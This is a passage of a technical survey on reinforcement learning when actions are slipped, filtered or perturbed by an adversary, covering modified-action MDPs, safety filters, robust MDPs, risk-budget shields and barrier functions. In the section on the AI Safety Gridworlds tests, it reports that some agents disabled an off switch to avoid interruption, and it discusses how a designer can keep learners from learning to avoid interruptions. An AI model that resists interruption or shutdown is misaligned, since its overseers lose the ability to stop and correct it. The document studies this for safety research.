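Langlois and Everitt analyze this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a|π,s) that gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. A slip is a simple case, in which P_A averages the noise kernel N over the policy's commands. The learner in their model sees the executed action and updates that action's value.

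They then take several objectives that are equivalent in an ordinary MDP and ask what each one leads to when something modifies the actions.

The first objective is reward maximization, which means choosing the policy with the highest total reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by running many slightly different policies and favouring those that score best. Since the scores include the effect of any modification, the best policy under this objective is the best one for the modified problem.

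The second is Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s',·)].

Here a is the executed action. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same as if every command took effect exactly. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution as long as every action takes effect in every state infinitely often, so the modification affects which experiences the agent has but not what it eventually learns from them.

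The other two objectives replace the maximum with the value of a particular next action, as Sarsa does. The virtual version draws that action from the agent's own policy, even if a different action takes effect in the environment. This also leads to the policy that would be best without modifications. The empirical version uses the next action that took effect. Its values therefore account for modifications at every later step, but the agent still chooses its current action as if it were certain to take effect.

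| Algorithm | Allows for changes to the current action | Allows for changes to later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it takes the noise into account. On-policy methods learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy methods can learn about a different one. The table shows that virtual Sarsa, an on-policy method, ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies differ from each other, although both are on-policy.

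Another weakness of the empirical objective is that it may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same choice, but if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, action 2 happens instead. For an agent that chooses action 1, action 3 looks better, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the agent then always chooses action 3, the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 looks better again. Mixing the two doesn't help, because action 3 then still looks better than action 1. Ordinary slips don't depend on the whole policy, so the example matters more for supervisors and filters than for slipping wheels.

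A second small experiment isolates the current action. The agent chooses once among three options with rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favours whichever options the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settle on the first option and earn −0.46 on average. An evolution strategy learns to command mostly the worst option and earns 0.55. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that directly adjusts the policy in whatever way seems to raise the reward. It did worst, at −0.54, and they leave an exact account of its behaviour to later work. So we can't be sure from the table above what policy-gradient methods will do.

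### Who drinks the whisky?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test in which the agent decides whether its later actions will be reliable. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 point for each step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5 points, and it can observe whether it has drunk. A good agent walks around the flask, because drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, which makes most of its later moves random and the trip to the gold much longer.

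Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent. The version with a Q-learning update drank the whisky and earned less, while the version with a Sarsa update avoided it. They attribute this to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. They write that off-policy algorithms "learn what is the best policy if it could be followed", and the best policy after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold.

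Their set-up suggests that the label is too coarse. Rainbow normally adds up the actual rewards over several steps before it uses its estimate of the best next action. Leike and colleagues switched this off because, with three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those sums include the rewards from a few drunken steps, so the noise partly affects the learned values even though the update is otherwise that of Q-learning.

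Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with their four algorithms on a smaller grid, four cells wide and two high instead of six by three. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so Langlois and Everitt biased these moves away from the gold. After the drink, a random move replaces the agent's command 90% of the time. The random move is left or down with probability 40% each, and right or up with probability 10% each. An agent that commands "right", towards the gold, therefore moves right only 19% of the time and left 36% of the time. In the original test, the drink changed the agent's own exploration rate. Here the environment alters the agent's commands instead, which makes the two versions of Sarsa differ.

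Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. The published curves average 15 training runs per algorithm. (An appendix describes ten, and reports that all the runs of a given algorithm ended in the same behaviour.)

Q-learning wrongly values the state after the drink as if the agent would walk to the gold sober, so drinking looks like a gain of 5 with no downside. More training does not correct this, because the agent's random moves while drunk teach it only what each executed move leads to. Empirical Sarsa avoids the flask because the values it learns for the later states include the effects of the random moves.

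In a companion test with an off switch, the two algorithms that drank the whisky left the switch alone, and the two that avoided the whisky disabled it to prevent interruptions.

### Which action to log

Q-learning ignores the noise in these experiments because it learns from the executed action. It takes the noise into account when it learns from the commanded action instead.

In the corridor from the first section, an agent on the edge row might command "forward" but slip and fall, for a reward of −100. Suppose its current value for "forward" is −10, its value for "step towards the cliff" is −100, and the step size is 0.1.

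| Action in the log | Value of "forward" afterwards | Value of "step towards the cliff" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded ("forward") | −10 + 0.1 × (−100 + 10) = −19 | −100 |
| Executed ("step towards the cliff") | −10 | −100 |

If the log records the commanded action, the fall lowers the value of "forward". Over many transitions, that value comes to reflect how often the command ends in a fall. The noise is then part of the environment, and Q-learning solves the MDP with the transition model P' from the first section. If the log records the executed action, the fall only lowers the value of stepping towards the cliff.

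Whether Q-learning uses commanded or executed actions can change which route it chooses. With p = 0.05 and C = 100, and falls scored as before, the average total penalty is about 50 on the edge route and about 15 on the outer route. Q-learning with commanded actions learns this and takes the outer route. With executed actions, it values the edge route at −10 and the outer route at −12, as if it had trained without slips, and takes the edge route however often it has fallen. Empirical Sarsa would count the risk on nine of the ten moves along the edge, all but the current one, which is enough to make it choose the outer route. But if the agent started on the edge and only its first move were dangerous, empirical Sarsa would count none of the risk.

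When slips and actuator noise will be present in deployment, the commanded action is the one to log. On hardware it is often the only option, because the software may not directly measure what the motor did. Logging the wrong action is more likely in simulators, where both actions are available. Langlois and Everitt confirm that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would avoid the whisky if they observed the action before its modification. They add that this works only when the modification depends on the policy solely through its choice in the current state, which excludes the supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

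Sometimes a designer wants the learner to ignore a modification to its actions. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would not learn to avoid interruptions, so they had to change their code to make Rainbow update its value estimate for the action that took effect instead of the one it had proposed. A designer may also want this when a supervisor stops an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but will not be there in deployment. If the log records the rescue as the result of the command "steer off the road", that command will look harmless to the learner.

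Logging executed actions removes this false credit, but the car still doesn't learn that leaving the road is dangerous, because the supervisor always blocks that action. The action's estimated value therefore never changes from its initial setting. If all the values start at zero and every real outcome is negative, the blocked action can even end up with the highest value. The convergence proof excludes this case by requiring that every action takes effect in every state, and Langlois and Everitt warn that ε-greedy exploration cannot guarantee this when something else modifies the actions.

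### Safety filters in the policy or in the environment

A safety filter changes actions on purpose. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three designs. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may come from a backup controller or a random draw. Action projection substitutes the closest safe action. Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, so no correction is needed. All three kept the agent safe in tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and replacement had the best average performance across five learning algorithms.

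The guarantee holds only if the filter's model covers every disturbance the machine can meet. If the wheels can slip after the filter approves a command, the model has to include those slips, and the filter could then certify neither row in the corridor.

With projection, the designer again has to decide whether the filter that modifies the actions belongs to the environment or the policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two options in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the filter is part of the environment, the learner works with its original commands and sees only their results. If it is part of the policy, the learner works with the filter's safe actions.

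Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the safety filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, although the choice resembles the one between logging commanded and executed actions. The state leads to a command, the command to a safe action and the safe action to the next state, and the filter's placement only determines which of these steps count as the policy. The policy version differs from Q-learning on executed actions because it also applies the filter to the next action when it estimates values, and it calculates how a change in the current command would change the filter's output. It can do this because the filter is a known function. The outcome of a slip isn't known in advance, so it is simpler to leave that noise in the environment.

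The filter's placement can still affect how well the algorithm learns. For algorithms such as A2C, which use a random policy and learn only the values of states, the updates are identical in both placements. For TD3, which learns a deterministic policy and the values of actions, Markgraf and colleagues describe a problem they call action aliasing. Suppose the filter limits a motor's torque to 1. Commands of 1.2 and 3 then have the same result, so lowering the command from 3 to 1.2 doesn't change the reward. If the filter is in the policy, the learning signal in that direction is always zero. If it is in the environment, the signal disappears only when the learned values are perfect, and errors in them can leave a slope that the algorithm can use.

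One remedy is to penalize the distance between the command and the safe action. The penalty goes into the reward if the filter is part of the environment, and into the learner's objective if the filter is part of the policy. In the objective, the penalty either covers each step alone or includes future penalties, which a second set of learned values adds up.

| TD3 task (mean return, higher is better) | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With penalty |
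|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |

The environment placement is better without a penalty in every task but the pendulum, while the policy placement is better with a penalty in every task but the quadrotor, where the two are close. The penalties look somewhat better here than they are, because each figure is the best result among several settings and the results vary widely (a standard deviation of about 20 in the navigation task). The policy placement also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

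The filter was active throughout, so the returns don't show how much each policy relied on it. In the quadrotor task with the filter in the environment, it corrected the TD3 policy about 194 times per episode. The strongest penalty reduced this to about 46. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, the same penalty increased the corrections from about 84 to 97 and lowered the return. A policy that needs 194 corrections per episode can have a violation rate of zero without having learned to act safely, and it may fail once the filter is off.

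## What do robust Markov decision processes guarantee?

A robust Markov decision process guarantees a minimum level of performance under every transition model in a chosen set. The guarantee applies to the real machine if the machine's behaviour is in that set. It doesn't guarantee caution, since in the corridor one reasonable-looking set leads to the detour and another leads to the edge.

The earlier calculations assumed a known slip probability p. An ordinary MDP can handle a wheel that slips on exactly 5% of moves, while a robust MDP is designed for a wheel that slips on some unknown share of moves between 1% and 10%. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002, an early version of a 2005 journal article) reserves the word "uncertainty" for the first case and calls the second "ambiguity", although researchers still call the collection of candidate models in a robust MDP an uncertainty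 set. The range matters because the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities that engineers often estimate badly (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*).

### Planning against an imaginary adversary

For each state s and action a, let U(s,a) be the set of probability distributions that might govern the next state. A robust planner scores each policy by its expected return under the least favourable model, and looks for the policy with the highest score. It finds this policy by solving the robust Bellman equation:

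V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s,a) of E_P[r + γV(s')] ].

A robust Markov decision process describes a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the transition probabilities that hurt the agent most. The adversary is only a way to calculate the worst case.

The equation gives the right answer only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices anywhere else. Iyengar proves that the planner can then compute the worst case one step at a time, and that the agent gains nothing by randomising or by remembering how it reached its current state. The extra computation is modest. Iyengar says it multiplies the total by a factor that typically grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*,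 describe a version with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

In the corridor, suppose that p lies between 0.01 and 0.1 and that a fall carries a penalty of 100 steps. More slipping is worse on both routes, so the adversary always picks 0.1. The edge route then comes to 75.1 steps and the outer route to 22.5, so the robust policy takes the outer route. Robust planning here is the same as ordinary planning for the noisiest model in the set.

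Robust planning therefore favours the edge, as ordinary planning does, when slips are very frequent and the penalty for a fall is only 10 steps. A planner that allows for any p up to 0.4 chooses the edge because its worst case is 19.9, compared with 21.1 on the outer row. If the true slip probability is 0.05, widening the set as a precaution raises the share of episodes with a fall from 2.6% to 40.1%, about a fifteenfold increase.

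### Where the worst case can send the agent

The shape of an uncertainty set determines where the adversary can put the extra probability. A common choice limits the total variation distance from the nominal model, which is the planner's best guess. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the nominal model is a noise-free corridor and the limit is 0.05, the adversary can move 5% of the probability on every step to any state, including the bottom of the cliff.

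| What can happen on each move with probability 0.05 | Edge route, 10 moves: episodes with a fall | Detour, 12 moves: episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lands in any state the adversary likes | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| The agent slips one cell towards the cliff | 40.1% | 2.6% |

(The second line treats the two sidesteps as safe, as before. In the first line no move is safe.)

The two lines of the table have the same cliff and agent but allow the adversary different slips. If the adversary can throw the agent off the cliff from anywhere, every step carries the same risk, as in the earlier example, so the shorter route is also safer. The robust policy then follows the cliff edge, however large the penalty for falling. If slips can only reach neighbouring cells, the robust policy takes the detour whenever the penalty is large enough.

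Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that a total variation set lets the adversary choose any state as a successor, whereas sets based on the chi-squared distance or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence allow only the nominal model's successors. The KL divergence of a model P from the nominal model P₀ is the sum of P(s') log(P(s')/P₀(s')) over the next states s', and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to a state that P₀ rules out. If the nominal slip probability is 1%, a KL radius of about 0.041 allows it to rise to 5%, but every slip still ends in a neighbouring cell.

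A KL set fails in a different way when the simulator has no noise. Each command then has only one possible outcome, so every other distribution has infinite KL divergence from the simulator's, and a set of any finite radius contains only the simulator. Robust training is then the same as ordinary training. This is an easy mistake to make because most reinforcement learning research uses deterministic simulators. For a wheel or a motor, it is safer to start from the physics and list the states a bad command could put the machine in.

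### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics often call robust policies over-conservative. Rectangularity is one cause, because it lets the adversary combine misfortunes that could not happen together.

For example, a machine might follow a ten-move path with a drop on the left for the first five moves and on the right for the last five. A steady crosswind from an unknown side blows it sideways on 1% of moves. Because the wind keeps its direction, only five moves are dangerous, and the true worst-case failure rate is 4.9%. A rectangular adversary can reverse the wind halfway, which makes all ten moves dangerous and raises the failure rate to 9.6%. If falls are limited to 5% of episodes, a rectangular planner has to reject this path even though it meets the limit.

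A coupled set ties the adversary's choices together. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012), in which the adversary may depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. The corridor adversary that had one slip per episode was limited in this way.

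Ganguly and Ghosh note that without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard even with no separate safety constraint, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. The problem remains manageable for s-rectangular sets, which link only the actions available in one state. These sets would not help with the crosswind, because it links different places along the path.

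More data can also make the uncertainty set smaller. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes how to use observed transitions to build a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. This reduces pessimism about quantities the engineer can measure, but not the pessimism that comes from assuming an adversary can reverse the wind.

### When reward and safety have different worst cases

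A robust constrained MDP adds a safety limit. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those whose worst-case cost stays below the limit d:

maximise min over P of V_reward(π, P), subject to max over P of V_cost(π, P) ≤ d.

The worst case for the reward and the worst case for a requirement can come from different models. Ma and colleagues show this with a two-state example, which we can picture as a machine that is either working or cooling down. The machine earns 1 for each step of work. While working, it can carry on or try to cool. If it tries to cool, it keeps working with probability p and otherwise cools for one step. The planner knows only that p is between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is lowest when p is 0.25, because the machine then works least, but a requirement to spend enough time cooling is hardest to meet when p is 0.75. The planner has to guard against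 both values, although no real machine has both at once.

Because of this, a standard method for ordinary constrained MDPs does not work here. The method multiplies the constraint by a weight λ, adds it to the reward, and adjusts λ until the constraint holds. It relies on strong duality, which means that the best weighted problem has the same value as the original one.

With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted cooling time of at least 0.1, the best policy tries to cool on about 42% of its working steps and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. No value of λ leads to this policy. Never cooling maximises the weighted objective when λ is below about 2.45, and trying to cool at every opportunity maximises it when λ is higher. At the switching point, these two extremes tie at 1.755, while the best constrained policy scores only 1.727. The difference of about 0.027 is the duality gap.

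With one known value of p, discounted working time and cooling time always add up to 2. At the critical weight all the policies tie, and the algorithm can settle on the mixture that just meets the constraint. The robust problem takes these two numbers from different machines, so they no longer always add up to 2. Ma and colleagues add that a gap removes the usual argument that an algorithm based on λ will succeed, but doesn't prove that every such algorithm will fail.

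### What the 2025 methods prove and measure

Ma and colleagues avoid λ with rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), an algorithm that estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint. If a constraint fails, the next update improves that constraint's value. If all the constraints hold, RRPO saves the policy and raises its reward target. If the reward later drops below the target, the next update improves the reward.

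After T updates, the expected shortfall in worst-case reward is at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, where c is the largest total variation distance between two models in the set. The bound on constraint violation has the same form. If the slip probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1, c is 0.1, and more training doesn't remove that term. The guarantee therefore weakens as uncertainty about the noise grows. The first version of the paper omitted the term, and the authors added it after a public review. They also say that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have a bound of the same form, so the theorem alone doesn't show that RRPO is safer than an ordinary constrained method.

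The experiments do show a difference between RRPO and CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it builds on. Both were trained without slips and tested with them in a 4 × 6 grid, where a short path runs close to obstacles and a longer one stays away from them. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO learned the shortest. It isn't obvious that the uncertainty set caused this difference. Ma and colleagues used a set that limits how much probability can move but not which states it can move to, and in the corridor a set like that gave the outer row no advantage. Perhaps the allowance for the worst case used up most of the permitted cost, leaving too little for the collisions that the learner's own random actions cause beside obstacles.

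Two other tests had no slips. In one, a simulated car had to climb a hill under stronger gravity than in training, and RRPO exceeded the speed limit much less than CRPO. In the other, which used a simulated running robot, a method with a robust reward objective and no constraint scored highest but broke the energy limit.

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the weight λ and trains the adversary alongside the policy. Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that here limits how far the policy's probabilities move in each update. The error in the weighted objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T with exact gradients and to 1/T^(1/3) with gradients estimated from samples. In tests, the method had a better penalised return than two robust baselines, both on average and in the worst case. This return combines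 reward and violations in one number, so it can improve without violations falling.

Bossens and Nitanda assume that for every model in the set some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and they state that this gives a zero duality gap. That is true for any single model, but the cooling machine also meets the condition and its robust problem still has a gap. If the adversary must use one value of p for both reward and cooling, as in their weighted objective, the best weighted value is 1.9, even further from the true optimum of 1.727. An algorithm can therefore converge quickly on the weighted objective without converging to the best safe policy.

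Ganguly and Ghosh ask how much data a robust constrained method needs. They first prove that an agent may do better by keeping track of the past, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. For example, a machine that has cooled for long enough can work for the rest of the episode, but its current state doesn't include whether it has done so. Their algorithm therefore adds the remaining requirement to the state.

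Memory also makes the worst case depend on whether the adversary commits to one model before the episode, like a motor that is already worn, or reacts to events as they happen, like an attacker. Ganguly and Ghosh construct a policy that only just meets its constraint against the committed adversary and violates it against the reacting one. They adopt the reacting adversary, and a guarantee against it also holds against the committed one.

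Learning the policy requires a number of samples of order |S||A|H⁵/ε², up to logarithmic factors, from a simulator that can be queried at any state. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the bound by 32. The learned policy is guaranteed to do about as well only as policies that meet the requirement along every possible trajectory, not merely on average. No policy does that in the corridor, because under any policy some run of slips ends in a fall. The result is more useful for quantities that build up gradually, such as cooling time or fuel.

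### Shields that spend a risk budget

All three methods are designed to produce a good final policy and allow some violations during training. A shield restricts the agent's choices from the first training step.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds its shield from β(s), the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. β satisfies an equation much like Bellman's. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it is the lowest average β of the next state that any action can achieve. Ordinary value iteration approaches β from below and could make a state look safer than it is, so the shield uses a method that gives an upper bound.

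The agent begins each episode with a risk budget, say 5%. Whenever it acts, it divides the budget among the states that might come next. The average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its β. If the agent follows these rules, its total probability of failure stays within 5%, both during and after training.

In the corridor with p = 0.05, the outer route uses 2.6% of the budget. The agent may use the rest, for example by taking the edge route in about 6% of episodes and the outer route in the others, which brings the overall risk to 5%. If the reward measures only speed, a learner has an incentive to do this. A shield keeps the violation rate within a limit, but it doesn't make the agent take less risk than the limit allows.

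The experiments included grids in which the agent moved in a random wrong direction 4% or 10% of the time. In two of them, lava lay between the start and the goal, and the shield allowed a 1% risk of falling in. An unshielded agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, learned almost at once to head straight up. The shielded agent took longer to learn, but it found the bridge in one grid and the way round the lava in the other. It stayed within the risk limit throughout training. Two standard constrained algorithms also learned to respect the limits, but neither earned a good reward in every task.

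These results depend on knowing the probabilities that matter for safety, including the slip rate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces these probabilities with intervals estimated from data and applies the budget rules to the worst model within those intervals. The intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, and when they do, the safety guarantee holds for the real system.

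Suppose a machine has made n moves without slipping. Under the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, the type the 2026 shield uses, p could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). After 100 moves without a slip, the upper limit is 3.6%, and the edge route might still fail in 31% of episodes. To certify a limit of one fall in twenty episodes, the engineer needs about 52 slip-free moves for the outer route and about 720 for the edge route. Until the machine has made those 720 moves, the robust shield has to forbid routine use of the edge, even if the wheel never slips. A real shield needs more data because it has to be right about many transitions at once.

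Data alone also cannot show that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues therefore assume either that the shield's designer knows which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Without such an assumption, the adversary could send the agent over the cliff from anywhere with some small probability, as the total variation set allows in the corridor.

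They compared their shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, using up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The tasks included a grid with bombs and a 10% slip rate, and a version of the game Pacman in which 10% of moves went wrong. With small and moderate samples, the shield built on point estimates often missed the required level of safety, although its agent earned good rewards. The robust shield met the requirement but its agent earned less, and this gap shrank as the data grew. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, even though this task permitted a 50% chance of being caught, compared with 5% in the version without slips.

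Each measured success rate comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. One failure in 15 gives a success rate of 93%, so a test of this size is too small to distinguish a 95% policy from a 93% one. The main support for the robust shield's safety is therefore the proof. The experiments are better evidence that point estimates are dangerous, because failures with point estimates were frequent.

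### Small risks over long runs

Both shields limit the risk of a whole run. A controller that limits only the risk of each step gives a much weaker guarantee, which erodes with time. At a risk of 0.0001 per step, the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 steps is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A robot that chooses ten actions a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To keep the chance of failure over that period at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million. If the risk per step never falls below some positive number, however small, the robot is certain to fail eventually.

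A risk budget avoids this erosion by subtracting each risk the agent takes from a fixed total, but the budget may be impossible to meet over a long run. If a machine can slip into danger from every state, its β is 1 when it runs forever, and no shield can lower it.

### Can noise be kept out with certainty?

Control engineers have tried to avoid the erosion altogether with barrier functions. A barrier function h(x) is positive in the safe region and zero on its boundary, like the distance to a cliff. Without noise, the machine stays safe as long as h never decreases at a rate greater than its current value. The machine can approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and never crosses.

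*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this condition to systems with continuous random disturbances by applying it to the average rate of change of h. Its Theorem 3 stated that the system would then stay safe for all time with probability one. Several later papers relied on the result.

Stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not guarantee safety with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, as a counterexample. Let h be the position x. Its average rate of change is 0, which is greater than −x wherever x is positive, so the barrier condition holds. But x does not stay positive. If it starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, it reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, within a hundred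 units with probability 92%, and eventually with certainty.

The proof divides time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, and uses induction to show that safety holds on each interval in turn. This argument fails because Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely many times as soon as it reaches that level. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment.

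So and colleagues repair the guarantee by using a function that grows to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h, where h is the distance to the boundary. If the noise in h has standard deviation σ per square root of unit time, the average push away from the boundary must then be at least about σ²/h when h is small, so doubling the noise quadruples the required push. With σ = 1, the push must be at least about 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at a distance of 0.01.

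A push that grows without limit is still not sufficient if it grows too slowly. So and colleagues prove that with constant noise, a push proportional to 1/√h leaves a positive probability of reaching the boundary, whereas σ²/(2h) is enough to prevent it. (The condition in the previous paragraph is somewhat stricter than necessary.)

No motor can push infinitely hard. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes the same need for unbounded control at the boundary and looks for ways to reduce the effort. If the motor can push no harder than 20 and σ = 1, the repaired condition already fails at a distance of 0.05. With a limited motor and noise that doesn't fade near the boundary, there is always some chance of crossing, so an engineer can offer at most a probability of staying safe. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier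 Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, propose a barrier function for calculating this probability.

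## How do adversarial action perturbations differ from random noise?

Random noise seldom pushes a machine in the most harmful direction, and its errors partly cancel over time. An adversary with the same budget always chooses that direction, so the same controller can look much less safe. If random moves replace 5% of the moves on the corridor's edge route, the agent falls in about 12% of episodes, compared with 40.1% if an adversary chooses the replacements.

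The adversary in the previous section chose transition probabilities. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) restricts the adversary to changing actions and defines two models, each with a parameter α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the noisy model, the executed action is always a blend, (1 − α)a + αā, of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā. Despite the model's name, ā need not be random. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the noisy model to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than expected.

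### Replacing an action now and then

Suppose each move has a probability α = 0.05 of being replaced by one of four moves chosen at random. A quarter of these replacements go towards the cliff, whereas an adversary's would all go that way. With random replacements, an agent on the edge has a 1.25% risk of falling per move and a 1 − 0.9875^10 = 11.8% risk over ten moves, ignoring replacements that send it backwards or away from the edge.

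| Who chooses the replaced 5% of moves | Edge row: episodes with a fall | Outer row: episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 11.8% | 0.16% |
| An adversary | 40.1% | 2.6% |

The adversary multiplies the failure rate by about 3.4 on the edge and by about 16 on the outer row. The factor is larger on the outer row because random noise has to push in the harmful direction twice in succession. Tests with random noise therefore underestimate the worst case most for policies that keep a margin. They also need many episodes, because at a failure rate of 0.16%, a test of 100 episodes has no falls about 85% of the time.

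The value of a state in the probabilistic model is

V(s) = (1 − α) max Q(s,a) + α min Q(s,b),

where the maximum is over the agent's actions and the minimum over the adversary's. In the edge cell from Sutton and Barto's grid, the best action was worth −10 and stepping off was worth −113. With α = 0.1, the cell is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−113) = −20.3, compared with −12.7 when the same share of moves was random.

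The agent's choice appears only in the first term of the formula, so it matters only when the agent's own action takes effect. In that case the action with the highest value is best, whatever the adversary had planned. The agent therefore gains nothing by being unpredictable, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. The adversary also has a deterministic best policy, so the worst case is an ordinary slip model in which the slip's direction depends on the state.

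This is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. The adversary can redirect a share α of the probability, but only to states that some available action could reach. Unlike the total variation set in the previous section, this one lets the adversary push an agent on the outer row only as far as the edge row, so the detour keeps its advantage. An engineer also needs to choose only one number. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some disturbances. One example is a gust stronger than the motors.

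The robust value is a guaranteed minimum for every way of replacing up to a share α of the actions, including at random. In this model chance decides when the adversary acts, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses the timing. Such an attacker can make the agent on the outer row fall with two replacements.

### Changing every action a little

In the noisy model with α = 0.1 and actions between −1 and 1, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.45 plus or minus 0.1, so the executed action lies between 0.35 and 0.55. A command of −1, for full braking, becomes an action between −1 and −0.8, so the adversary can remove up to a fifth of the braking force.

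For example, a car might stop in 100 metres at full braking force, over about a hundred control steps. If the adversary removes a fifth of that force at every step, the car needs 125 metres. If ā is instead drawn uniformly at random at every step, the braking force averages 0.9 of full force, and the car stops after about 111 metres, within about 3 metres in nearly every run. A car that starts to brake 115 metres from an obstacle would therefore pass almost every random test but fail the worst case. Worn brakes can also lose a fifth of their force on every step, so the worst case matters even without an attacker.

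The sum of errors that always point the same way grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the typical sum of independent random errors grows only with the square root of that number. If a machine's command is 0 and nothing corrects its errors, a hundred adversarial errors of 0.1 in the same direction move it by 10, while a hundred random errors, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, typically move it by about 0.6. Feedback reduces both figures, but the adversary can keep pushing against the correction.

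The best policy in the noisy model may have to be random. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. We can picture an obstacle straight ahead, where swerving hard to either side is good and going straight is bad. With α = 0.1, an agent that always commands 1 meets an adversary that always plays −1, and earns (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. No other deterministic command does better. An agent that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 earns, on average,

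½(0.9 + 0.1ā)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1ā)² = 0.81 + 0.01ā²,

which is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does. The coin helps because the adversary has to choose ā without seeing how it landed. It would not help against an attacker who reads each command before changing it.

### Solving for both players

Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic model by policy iteration. While the adversary's policy is fixed, its interference is ordinary execution noise, so a standard planner can find the agent's best policy. The adversary then switches, in every state, to the action with the lowest value under the two current policies. These two steps repeat until neither policy changes.

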